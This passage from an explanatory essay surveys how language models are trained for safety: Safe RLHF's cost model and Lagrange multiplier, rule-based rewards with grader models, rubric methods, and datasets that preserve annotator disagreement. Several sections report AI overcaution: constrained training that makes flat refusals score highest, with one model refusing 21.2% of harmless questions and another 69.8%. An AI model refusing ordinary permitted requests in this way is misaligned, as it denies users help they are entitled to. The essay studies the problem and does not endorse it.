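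The researchers partly concede that helpfulness and harm are hard to separate. Ji and colleagues call them "coupled", and *Safe RLHF* reports that annotators could struggle with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", which is why the team wrote detailed guides. The definition of helpfulness also changed between the datasets. BeaverTails told annotators to ignore correctness, while PKU-SafeRLHF put accuracy first. Under the PKU-SafeRLHF definition, a wrong drug dose can make an answer both less helpful and more harmful.

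Defenders of separate labels can reply that the two labels can be useful even if they are correlated, just as doctors record both height and weight. But if annotators also mark harmful answers down for helpfulness, training penalises harm twice, and the developer's published number no longer reflects the actual balance between helpfulness and harm.

### How Safe RLHF uses the two sets of labels

Safe RLHF trains two models on the labels. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model scores harm, and its zero point has to mean something, because training treats answers above zero as unsafe. Comparisons alone can't provide this, since they only fix the differences between scores. The safe/unsafe labels fix the zero point. For one pair of answers, the cost model's loss is

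loss = −ln σ(C(w) − C(l)) − ln σ(s(w) × C(w)) − ln σ(s(l) × C(l))

Here C is the cost, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The "winner" w is the more harmful of the two answers, and l is the other. The first term pushes the cost of w above the cost of l. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

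Suppose annotators label answer B in the barking-dog example unsafe and answer A safe, and the cost model gives B a cost of 2 and A a cost of −1. The three terms of the loss are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, which total 0.49. If the model had given them costs of 4 and 1 instead, the first term would be the same, but A's cost would have the wrong sign for a safe answer, and the total would rise to 1.38.

The language model then learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost under a limit:

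maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The developer decides how much harm to allow by choosing the number d. *Safe RLHF* set d to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to 3 in the other two, where the average cost therefore had to be −3 or lower. Anyone can read the value of d, but it is hard to say what an average cost of −3 means for users.

To enforce the limit, training scores each answer by R − λC, where λ is a multiplier that sets the price of harm. The algorithm adjusts λ as training goes on:

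ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × λ × (average C + d)

In the second round, λ started at 0.5 and the step size α was 0.04. If the average cost had been 1, the model would have been over the limit by 4. The update would have added 0.04 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.08 to the logarithm of λ, raising λ to about 0.54. With an average cost of −5, the model would have been 2 below the limit and λ would have fallen to about 0.48. The penalty for harm therefore rises while the model is too harmful and falls once it is safe enough. The group also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate values did worse than updating λ during training.

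### The problem of refusals

A flat refusal is almost always harmless, so a model can meet a limit on harm by refusing a lot. The reward model should discourage this because refusals score badly for helpfulness, but whether it succeeds depends on λ. The table uses invented rewards and costs for three answers to the barking-dog question:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 |
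|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, with the drug and dose | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| A, with earplugs and a complaint | 2 | −1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Flat refusal | −2 | −4 | −1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

B wins when harm has a low weight, A wins at the middle value, and the refusal wins when the weight is high. A is already safe, but the refusal gets extra credit because its cost is further below zero. The guidelines offer some protection, since annotators should rank a bare refusal below a safe answer that gives guidance. If the cost model learned this ranking perfectly, A would have the lower cost and the refusal would never win. The protection is weaker for boundary prompts, where a useful answer often carries a little risk and a refusal carries none.

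Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found signs of this problem in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They trained models with five methods on PKU-SafeRLHF's split labels and asked the models harmless factual questions. The Safe RLHF model refused 21.2% of the questions, the highest rate of the five. The lowest rate was 6.5%. All five methods used the same dataset, so split labels alone can't explain the difference.

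Liang and colleagues' own method refused 10.1%. It uses DPO to train one model on the helpfulness labels and another on the same labels reversed, then subtracts the second model's weights from the first's. The difference is a "preference vector", a set of weight changes that makes a model more helpful. They make another vector for harmlessness and add both to the original model in whatever proportions the developer wants. The developer can change these proportions within seconds and without retraining, which fits the Peking group's aim of an open and adjustable trade-off rather well. But when Liang and colleagues replaced DPO with PPO, the refusal rate rose to 69.8%. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also postpones the trade-off, by leaving the language model unchanged and balancing reward against cost while it writes.

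### Average harm and the worst case

Safe RLHF limits the average cost across answers, so very safe answers can offset dangerous ones. The original goal was to keep every answer's cost at or below zero, but the group used an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in an average. In their example, a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. They saw something similar in practice with a model whose average cost was already under the limit but whose answers were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training under the average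 limit didn't make it safer.

Their solution is to count every negative cost as zero. The safe answer in the example then can't offset the unsafe one, and the average becomes 2.5. With the invented numbers in the table, this change also removes the extra credit for refusing. Answer A and the refusal would both have a cost of zero, so A would score 2 and the refusal −2 at any value of λ. B would still score lower than A once λ rose above 0.5.

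This makes the position of the zero point even more important, and the cost model doesn't always put answers on the correct side of it. In *Safe RLHF*, it did so for about 96% of test answers in the first round but only about 85% in the next two, so some dangerous answers would carry no penalty.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on average cost but try to make sure that the model meets it. During training they use a pessimistic estimate of cost, the average plus a margin for uncertainty. They then test the finished model on prompts they had set aside and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

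For example, suppose the developer accepts a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model and tests it on 4,000 prompts. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5, the margin is about 0.1. With a limit of zero, a model with an average cost of −0.2 would pass, but one averaging −0.05 would fail because its true average might be above zero.

In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. If its true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues also compared the procedure with Safe RLHF at five limits, but ran only one trial at each. The procedure met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

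The guarantee applies to the average across answers, so a model that gives many cautious answers can meet it despite giving a terrible one. It also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training, but attackers have an incentive to send different ones. This version of the cost model also leaves the safe/unsafe terms out of its loss, so its training does not set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. A developer could therefore be 90% confident of meeting a limit without knowing how much harm that limit allows.

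*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the method's moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the high-probability guarantee to every version of the model used to collect human feedback during training, so annotators are less likely to encounter a dangerous model. It also allows several limits at once, for example on toxicity, deception and privacy violations. A developer could then be strict about privacy and more relaxed about rude language, but would need separate safety judgements for each.

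## The case for written rules and yes-or-no questions

Even with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, annotators still face the broad question of whether an answer is harmful. BeaverTails got usable labels only after breaking that question into 14 narrower ones. Advocates of written rules want to break up the whole judgement in the same way. The developer writes a policy for how the model should behave and turns it into small questions that a reader can settle by looking at the text. A formula then computes the verdict from the answers to these questions. Annotators could disagree about which barking-dog answer is better, but they would all agree that answer B names a drug and answer A doesn't.

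### Sparrow's 23 rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 written rules for Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot for answering factual questions. One rule bans threatening statements, and another bans financial advice but allows general questions about investing. The researchers took most of the risks covered by the rules from existing literature, because their starting model rarely produced harmful text unless someone provoked it. They also consulted a legal expert on the rules about legal, financial and medical advice. Each rule had to be short and make sense on its own, so that an annotator could apply it without knowing the others.

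Annotators had two tasks. In one, they picked the best of several replies. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the choices from the first task and a second model on the results of the second. The second model takes a conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule, so one model can cover all the rules. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a reply was its preference score plus its average score across the rules, after the researchers had put the two on a common scale.

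Annotators who tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training on preferences alone had made replies more popular but also increased rule-breaking, so the rule scores added information that the preferences lacked.

Training did not help, however, with stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, or medical and legal advice. The team had collected less data on those rules to protect annotators' well-being, and Sparrow often retrieved web pages that supported a bad answer. Many of the annotators who picked the best reply had never worked on the rule task, so they may have unknowingly rewarded replies that broke rules. Annotators also sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule.

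### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

Sparrow still needed people to judge more than 14,000 conversations. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) gave most of that work to a grader model, partly because of an earlier experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked answers to users who mentioned self-harm. Without being told to, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting such a habit usually means relabelling the data or collecting new data.

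The method starts with two documents. A content policy sorts requests into categories. OpenAI's example policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then assigns each category one of three response types:

| Response type | Example of a request | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Instructions for a crime | A brief apology and a statement that the model can't help |
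| Soft refusal | A method of suicide | An empathetic apology and encouragement to seek help, without the method |
| Comply | Classifying or summarising text about a crime | A full answer |

The "comply" categories include boundary prompts, so the policy counts a needless refusal as a fault.

Next, the developer breaks the behaviour policy into propositions. OpenAI used 21, for example that the answer contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's morals, or that it provides disallowed content. For each proposition, the grader model receives instructions and a few examples and answers "yes" or "no". The method uses the probabilities that the grader assigns to these two words to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. This estimate is called a feature. OpenAI's grader was a model trained only to be helpful, which turned out to be more precise at recognising disallowed content.

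The total reward for an answer adds these features to the score from an ordinary reward model:

total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. The reward model in this formula was trained only on helpfulness comparisons for prompts with no unsafe requests. When Mu and colleagues tested it on prompts that called for a refusal, its scores did not separate perfect refusals from bad refusals or from answers with disallowed content, so the weighted features have to make those distinctions.

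### One harmful prompt with four answers

To find the weights, the developer needs answers whose correct ranking is known. OpenAI had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, the model wrote a perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws, and an answer containing the disallowed content. Automated checks confirmed that each answer had the intended traits, and the policy determined the ranking, so nobody had to label these answers.

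Suppose a user asks how to poison a dog without a vet noticing, and the policy treats this as a request for criminal advice. The table shows invented scores for four answers on five of the propositions. The last column uses weights of 1 for an apology, 1 for a refusal, −1 for judgmental language, −1 for an illogical reply and −4 for disallowed content.

| Answer | Reward model | Apology | Refuses | Judgmental | Illogical | Disallowed | Total |
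|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Refusal that calls the user cruel | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Sudden remark about pizza | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Instructions for poisoning the dog | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Before fitting, all the weights are zero and the instructions come first, because the reward model finds them the most helpful. Fitting lowers a hinge loss. For a better answer a and a worse answer b, it is

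loss = max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

where R is the total reward. The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall. With zero weights, the short refusal trails the instructions by 1.5, which gives a loss of 2.5. Suppose the policy ranks the two flawed answers equally. That leaves five pairs to compare, and their losses add up to 9.5.

With the weights in the table, only one pair still has a nonzero loss. The pizza remark scores 0.6 higher than the instructions, so the loss is 0.4. A weight of −4.4 on disallowed content would bring that loss to zero. The weights would then stop changing, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would keep changing them.

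The real formula for hard refusals has 20 features. Fifteen are probabilities of single propositions, and five are probabilities of whole classes of answer, from "ideal" to "disallowed". To get these five, the method multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions for each class, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. An ideal hard refusal should apologise, refuse and avoid judging the user, so the short refusal's unscaled "ideal" score would be 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.81. Because the formula has so few weights, fitting it takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough for a low error rate.

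During reinforcement learning, Rule-Based Rewards use the formula to score every new answer directly, without first turning the rules into preference pairs. In methods that do create such pairs, the reward model can fail to learn a rule because too few pairs illustrate it. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards refused far fewer harmless requests than one trained on human safety ratings, but it also gave slightly more unsafe answers.

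### How much the grader matters

The method depends on the grader answering its yes-or-no questions correctly. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand, marking whether each proposition was true, and used them to refine the grader's instructions. From smallest to largest, the four grader models averaged 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% accuracy on these answers. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4. Its 94% may be slightly too high, since the researchers tuned the instructions on answers from the same set.

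An accuracy of 44% on yes-or-no questions is worse than flipping a coin. The smallest grader was right only 6% of the time about whether an answer said the model couldn't help, which is one of the most basic propositions. Even the largest grader was 99% accurate on insults but only 83% accurate on whether an answer fully complied with the request. That proposition is the closest to an overall judgement, because the grader has to decide whether the answer is complete and accurate. The lower accuracy on this broader question fits the argument for small questions quite well.

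Grading errors carry over to the reward. On prompts the model should answer, the formula ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons with the smallest grader and 1.5% with the largest. A small developer who can only run a small grader can therefore get a bad reward even from good rules.

### Choosing rules for each pair

OpenAI's policy covered only four kinds of content. A policy for everything a chatbot might encounter could need a hundred rules or more, and most would be irrelevant to any one prompt. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced RuleAdapter, a system that picks five rules for each pair of answers.

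They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. A large Llama model then scored answers on every rule from 0 to 1, so these are graded criteria and not strict yes-or-no questions. For each pair, the method ranks the rules by

|score of A − score of B| + γ × relevance

Relevance measures how close the rule's meaning is to the prompt's, and γ sets how much relevance counts. The answer with the higher average score on the top five rules is labeled the better one. To avoid scoring every pair on all 100 rules, the researchers trained a small model on 63,000 pairs to predict which five would matter.

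A rough calculation shows why fewer rules can be better. Suppose two answers differ by 0.4 on each of five rules, all in the same direction, and are equal on the other 95. The grader's errors in these differences are independent, average zero, and have a standard deviation of 0.2. Adding up all 100 rules gives a true difference of 2.0, but the combined error also has a standard deviation of 2.0, so the label would be wrong about 16% of the time. If the grader used only the five rules on which the answers differ, the label would almost never be wrong.

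Finding the five relevant rules is harder than this suggests. With the same errors, about four of the 95 irrelevant rules would show a difference above 0.4 by chance, and a method that selects for large differences would tend to pick them. The relevance term should help, as should predicting the rules with a model trained on many pairs.

The gains were modest. Li, Gao and colleagues' reward model was right 95.1% of the time on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can pick the better of two answers. Training on labels from all 100 rules gave 93.9%, and using five random rules gave 93.3%. According to *RuleAdapter* (2025), the conference version of the paper, the model still led the benchmark's safety ranking in May 2025.

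The team also used the method to relabel 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Overall accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 91.2% with the original human labels. Accuracy rose from 73% to 90% on one set of questions that a model should refuse, but fell from 94% to just under 90% on harmless prompts with alarming words. Some of the overall gain therefore came from extra caution, perhaps because all the rules in the pool were about safety.

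### Giving some rules less weight

Once the grader has scored several rules, the developer has to combine the scores. A simple average treats every rule as equally informative. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, found a cheap way to guess which rules deserve less weight. They chose ten rules from the RuleAdapter pool and had a Llama model score about 70,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of its scores, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread:

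H = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of answers that got a particular score. They also checked how often each rule gave the higher score to the answer that people had preferred. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on Anthropic's data and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to exp(−H/2), where H is the entropy of the rule's scores. A rule whose scores are spread evenly over ten values has an entropy of 2.30. A rule with 90% of answers at one score and 10% at another has an entropy of 0.33, so it gets about 2.7 times the weight of the first.

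According to the researchers, evenly spread scores predict preferences poorly because they look like guesses. One of the ten rules shows how this can happen. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, gives the rule with notably high entropy the title "Non-Encouragement of Violence", but the instruction to the grader reads, "The response should condemn violence." A lasagne recipe neither encourages nor condemns violence. The grader has no good basis for scoring most answers, so it probably gives a different score each time for reasons that have little to do with quality.

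The paper also argues mathematically for giving high-entropy rules less weight. Suppose a developer learned the weights from human preferences, starting near zero. If a rule is as likely to favour the worse answer as the better one, some pairs raise its weight and others lower it by about as much, so the weight hardly changes. This is correct, but it assumes the rule is uninformative, which high entropy doesn't guarantee. A rule could spread its scores evenly and still always score the better answer higher, but ENCORE would give it a low weight. A rule that gave every answer the same score would get the largest weight, though this would do little harm because it would add the same amount to both answers. Entropy is a useful warning sign that worked on these rules and datasets.

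On RewardBench's safety tasks, the ENCORE weights gave 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Using one randomly chosen rule gave 76.4%, so combining rules mattered more than the exact weights.

### Rubrics written for a single prompt

By 2026, some researchers were writing a new rubric for each prompt instead of looking for general rules that suit every prompt. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Binary Labels* for DiagSafe, a safety test from the Chinese company Tencent. They began with 204 provisions in public safety guidelines from places including the European Union, the United States and China. A language model merged these into 84 types of harm and drafted a specification of dangerous and permitted behaviour for each. Safety experts revised the drafts. Another model, Hy3, then read each test prompt with its specification and wrote the rubric.

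Each prompt's rubric has four or five safety items on average. Each item describes one harm that an answer could do, along with exemptions. An answer counts as unsafe if it meets at least one item and no exemption applies. Eight more yes-or-no questions, the same for every prompt, produce a separate usefulness score from 0 to 3, on which a bare refusal gets 1.

In one example, a user asks for a warm, humorous explanation of cream-gas canisters, including how it feels to inhale the gas and how to make the canisters. One model's answer described the sensation but stressed the nerve damage, and the grader marked it safe. A second answer dwelt on the pleasure with too little warning and broke two of the four rules. A third also explained how to make the canisters and where to get them, and broke all four. The last two answers would get the same safe/unsafe label.

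Experts judged 251 of 252 sampled rubrics reasonable. The researchers then compared graders with human labels on 236 answers. Hy3 matched the human label 95.3% of the time with the rubric and 87.3% with only a general safety instruction, a difference of 19 answers. Giving it the full specification for the type of harm didn't help (86.9%). The specification contained much of the same policy as the rubrics, so this is good evidence for interpreting the policy in advance for each prompt. Two other graders also did better with the rubrics, but reached only about 90%. Hy3 had written the rubrics, which may have given it an advantage.

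DiagSafe evaluates finished models and has not been used to supply training rewards. Li, Huang and colleagues also warn that specifications drafted by a model may miss rare, new or very local harms.

### Rubrics for agents

An agent, a language model that acts through tools such as file systems and web searches, can do harm before it writes a reply. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents using rubrics that cover which tools the agent calls, what it passes to them, what it tells the user, and whether it completes the task.

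GPT-5.1 wrote the yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,353 training tasks by filling in templates, such as one requiring the agent to call a particular tool. Code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused, which needs a grader model. Each of the four areas gets a score of 2p − 1, where p is the weighted share of its criteria that the agent met, so an agent that met criteria carrying a third of the weight would score −0.33. An agent that breaks certain critical criteria gets a fixed penalty, however well it did otherwise. The final reward is a weighted average of the four scores, with a deduction if the agent leaves out its reasoning. The team added this deduction because agents might skip the reasoning to satisfy the safety criteria.

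Training with RUBAS cut the average risk score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 52.7% to 15.9% across four safety tests. A simpler reward, based only on whether the agent refused and which tools it used, cut the score to 24.2%. The model's score on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. RUBAS reduced risk less on another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 37.1% to 28.2%.

Loye and colleagues also removed one area of criteria at a time. Removing the criteria for replies lowered the safety score by 12 points. Removing the criteria for what the agent passes to tools raised the score by 6 points but made the model worse at using tools. The tool criteria may therefore be useful partly because they help the model do tasks properly, and a developer looking only at the safety score might have discarded them.

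People revised the rubrics for 200 of the tasks and generally made them stricter, mostly because GPT-5.1 had left criteria too lenient or too vague. A criterion may also be easy for a program to check and still be the wrong one. The tasks were also synthetic, so they may lack some of the ambiguity of real instructions.

### What the rules leave undecided

The strongest objection to written rules is that somebody still has to interpret them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares annotators to judges, who must apply general laws to cases the lawmakers didn't foresee. The principles settle the choice between two answers only when at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other (consensus). They don't settle it when they favour different answers (conflict) or when none of them favours either answer (indifference). The two barking-dog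 answers are a case of conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm.

Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o apply 21 principles, which an earlier project had collected from the public, to pairs of responses from Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. Even when the principles agreed, annotators went against them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

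The paper calls those choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The annotators did not work from these 21 principles, so they may have cared about something not on the list, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. Still, the figures show that a reasonable list of principles can't explain much of the existing human data.

Making the principles more specific reduces conflicts between them but leaves more response pairs that no principle covers. Adding principles to cover those pairs creates new conflicts.

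Defenders of rules can reply that a proposition such as "the answer contains an apology" needs far less interpretation than "avoid harm". When two propositions conflict, the developer has already written in the behaviour policy which fault is worse. As with split labels, the developer makes that choice once, and outsiders could criticise it if the developer published the policy.

But some of the hardest judgements come before any proposition applies. Before scoring an answer to the barking-dog prompt, OpenAI's method has to classify the request as criminal advice or not. If it does, a dog-sitter who asks is refused, but if it doesn't, an angry neighbour gets an answer. People agreed with the automated system on 85% of the training prompts it marked as safe to answer, 90% of those it marked for hard refusal and 96% of those it marked for soft refusal. Agreement was therefore lowest on the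 prompts marked as safe to answer, where a mistake means either a needless refusal or a dangerous answer.

A written policy also raises the question of who writes it. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated and leave the process out of their paper. Researchers wrote Sparrow's rules, while GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the criteria for RuleAdapter and RUBAS. In Coyne's terms, all of these methods treat annotation as applying the developer's views, not as representing the public. DiagSafe partly addresses this by using published guidelines from several governments, which have some public standing.

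Written rules can also miss faults that nobody listed. The chatbot that credited its son Cody with advice about dogs and cats would have broken Sparrow's rule against pretending to have a human identity, but none of RuleAdapter's rules unless GPT-4 had happened to generate a similar one. Defenders point out that OpenAI's formula keeps the ordinary reward model, which can judge qualities that are hard to write down, such as whether an essay is coherent. This works for faults that make an answer less helpful, but it works badly for unlisted harms because that reward model was trained only to score helpfulness and may rate a harmful answer highly for being thorough.

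The best reply is probably that rules are easy to correct. A developer who finds a gap can add a proposition, label some examples, adjust the grader's instructions and refit the weights in minutes, and the change applies to every future answer. Retraining the model takes longer, but the developer doesn't have to bring back annotators or discard their old work.

Each correction can cause new mistakes, though. OpenAI's behaviour policy discourages giving specific resources to users in distress, and the researchers marked down an answer that gave a US hotline number. This addresses the annotators' habit of recommending that hotline to everyone, but anyone applying the policy literally would also mark down an answer that gave a user in Britain the correct British number.

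## The case for keeping annotators' differences in the data

A written policy gives everyone the same verdict, but the right verdict can depend on where a person lives. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who sends a photo of a clock and asks, "Should I gift this?" Answering yes is fine in most places, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as one for attending a funeral, so the gift is taboo. Two annotators could label a yes answer differently and each be right about the people they know.

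Supporters of the fourth view think that many safety questions have no single right label. They want datasets to record who gave each label and some information about that person. A developer who needs one answer still has to merge the labels, but does so later, using a deliberately chosen rule that others can replace.

### Datasets that record who said what

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had large groups judge the same conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected detailed profiles of people from 75 countries and let them choose what to talk about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released Community Alignment, a dataset with many comparisons per person and some prompts that many people judged. The table compares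 these three datasets with Anthropic's.

| Dataset | Size | Annotators | Annotators per item | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 169,352 comparisons | 115 | 1 | A choice between two answers |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 104, in the US | 104 | Yes, no or unsure on 16 safety questions |
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 160, in the US and India | 60 to 70 | The same, on 24 questions |
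| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | 1 | A score for each answer, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | The best of four answers, often with a reason |

The DICES questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political opinions and breaches of policy. A conversation counts as unsafe if any answer is "yes". Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority 34% of the time. In 30% of conversations the experts saw a danger and the majority didn't, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A dataset with only majority labels would therefore list about 105 conversations as safe that the experts considered unsafe. Keeping every annotator's answers shows how many agreed with the experts on each conversation, but not who was right. Aroyo and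 colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from mistakes.

PRISM participants described their values in a survey before scoring answers from up to four of 21 models. They scored each answer with a slider, which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they never saw. Participants wrote their own prompts, so PRISM can't show how a large group would split on one particular answer. It is better suited to studying who benefits from a choice of annotators. Kirk and colleagues drew groups of US participants, used each group's ratings to choose one model, and measured how well that model suited other people. Models chosen by groups of 100 men tended to serve the whole population less well than models chosen by 100 representative participants. Models chosen by groups of 100 white participants served the population slightly better on average than those chosen by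 representative groups, but served non-white participants worse. Even the most popular model was participants' first choice only 45% of the time when it was among the models they saw.

Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. The researchers had written or edited three of these to differ in values. Some contrasted religion and tradition with secular reasoning, and others economic and physical security with self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. English answers from 21 language models nearly all leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

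This matters for data collection because annotators can only choose from the answers they see. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, a traditional one appeared in only 15% of sets on average. Asking a model for four answers with "diverse values" raised that to 60%. The prompts in this study were mostly harmless, but the problem also applies to dangerous requests. If all the answers to the barking-dog question are refusals, the data can't show that anyone would have preferred advice about earplugs.

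### Newer collections and their limits

*Pluralis v0.1* has 6,448 prompts from six Asia-Pacific countries, and each prompt pairs a short text with an image. Three local annotators judged each answer in a sample, giving one label for safety and another for cultural appropriateness. The answer that cheerfully says yes to the clock is safe but inappropriate. Advice to pack an e-cigarette for a trip to Singapore is unsafe, because it is illegal to bring one into the country.

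In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts of medium to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm, and less about clearly harmless ones. Systems that adapted to individual annotators predicted the ratings better than systems that made the same prediction for everyone. The annotators rated only the prompts, so their ratings don't show what a good answer to the self-harm question would be.

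For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rate and write criteria for good answers. One of the 986 prompts comes from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The full version of the dataset keeps both criteria, while a shorter version keeps up to four compatible ones per prompt. Both versions predicted the crowd's ranking of new answers about equally well, at 75% and 76% of pairs. However, each version gives an answer the same score for every reader, so the test could not show what developers lose by removing conflicting criteria.

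*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study in Malaysia, had three participants judge three answers to each of 107 prompts and let them accept more than one. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority approval, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most participants accepted. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The result therefore supports letting annotators accept more than one answer, but it is weak evidence that cultural differences explain why they did.

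A record of annotators' choices also leaves out their reasons. People with different priorities can want the same response, and someone may prefer an answer just because it reads well. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore both how a model should respond in a situation and which values should take priority.

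A narrow group of annotators can miss content that other groups consider unsafe. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) sorted annotators into four broad cultural groups, using the same two value scales as the five-country study. They looked for items that most people in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets they could test, and about 3% when they required stronger evidence. In DICES-990, one group accounted for 107 of the 130 such conversations. A developer who hired nobody from that group would probably label those 107 conversations safe.

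### What a vote leaves out

Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from getting answer A instead of B, and the other 40% lose 10. A wins the vote by 60 to 40, but the average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so people are worse off on average with A. If the minority lost only 0.1, the average would be +0.56, but the vote would be the same, so the reward model would give A the same lead in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic version. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the money.

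They prove that no analysis of the comparisons can fully solve this problem. In their model, each person attaches a value to each answer and picks the answer with the higher value. The training method receives the choices but not the hidden context, such as who made them. Even with unlimited comparisons, any method that always turns the same data into the same scores will sometimes fail to rank answers by their average value. In the 60/40 example, the method would need to distinguish a loss of 10 from a loss of 0.1, but the data are identical in both cases.

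Their result about Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins, has stronger assumptions. It applies to a fixed set of answers, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often. The reward model must also be able to give each answer any score, apart from a mild penalty on large scores. Real reward models have limited data and must estimate scores for new answers, so Borda count describes them only approximately.

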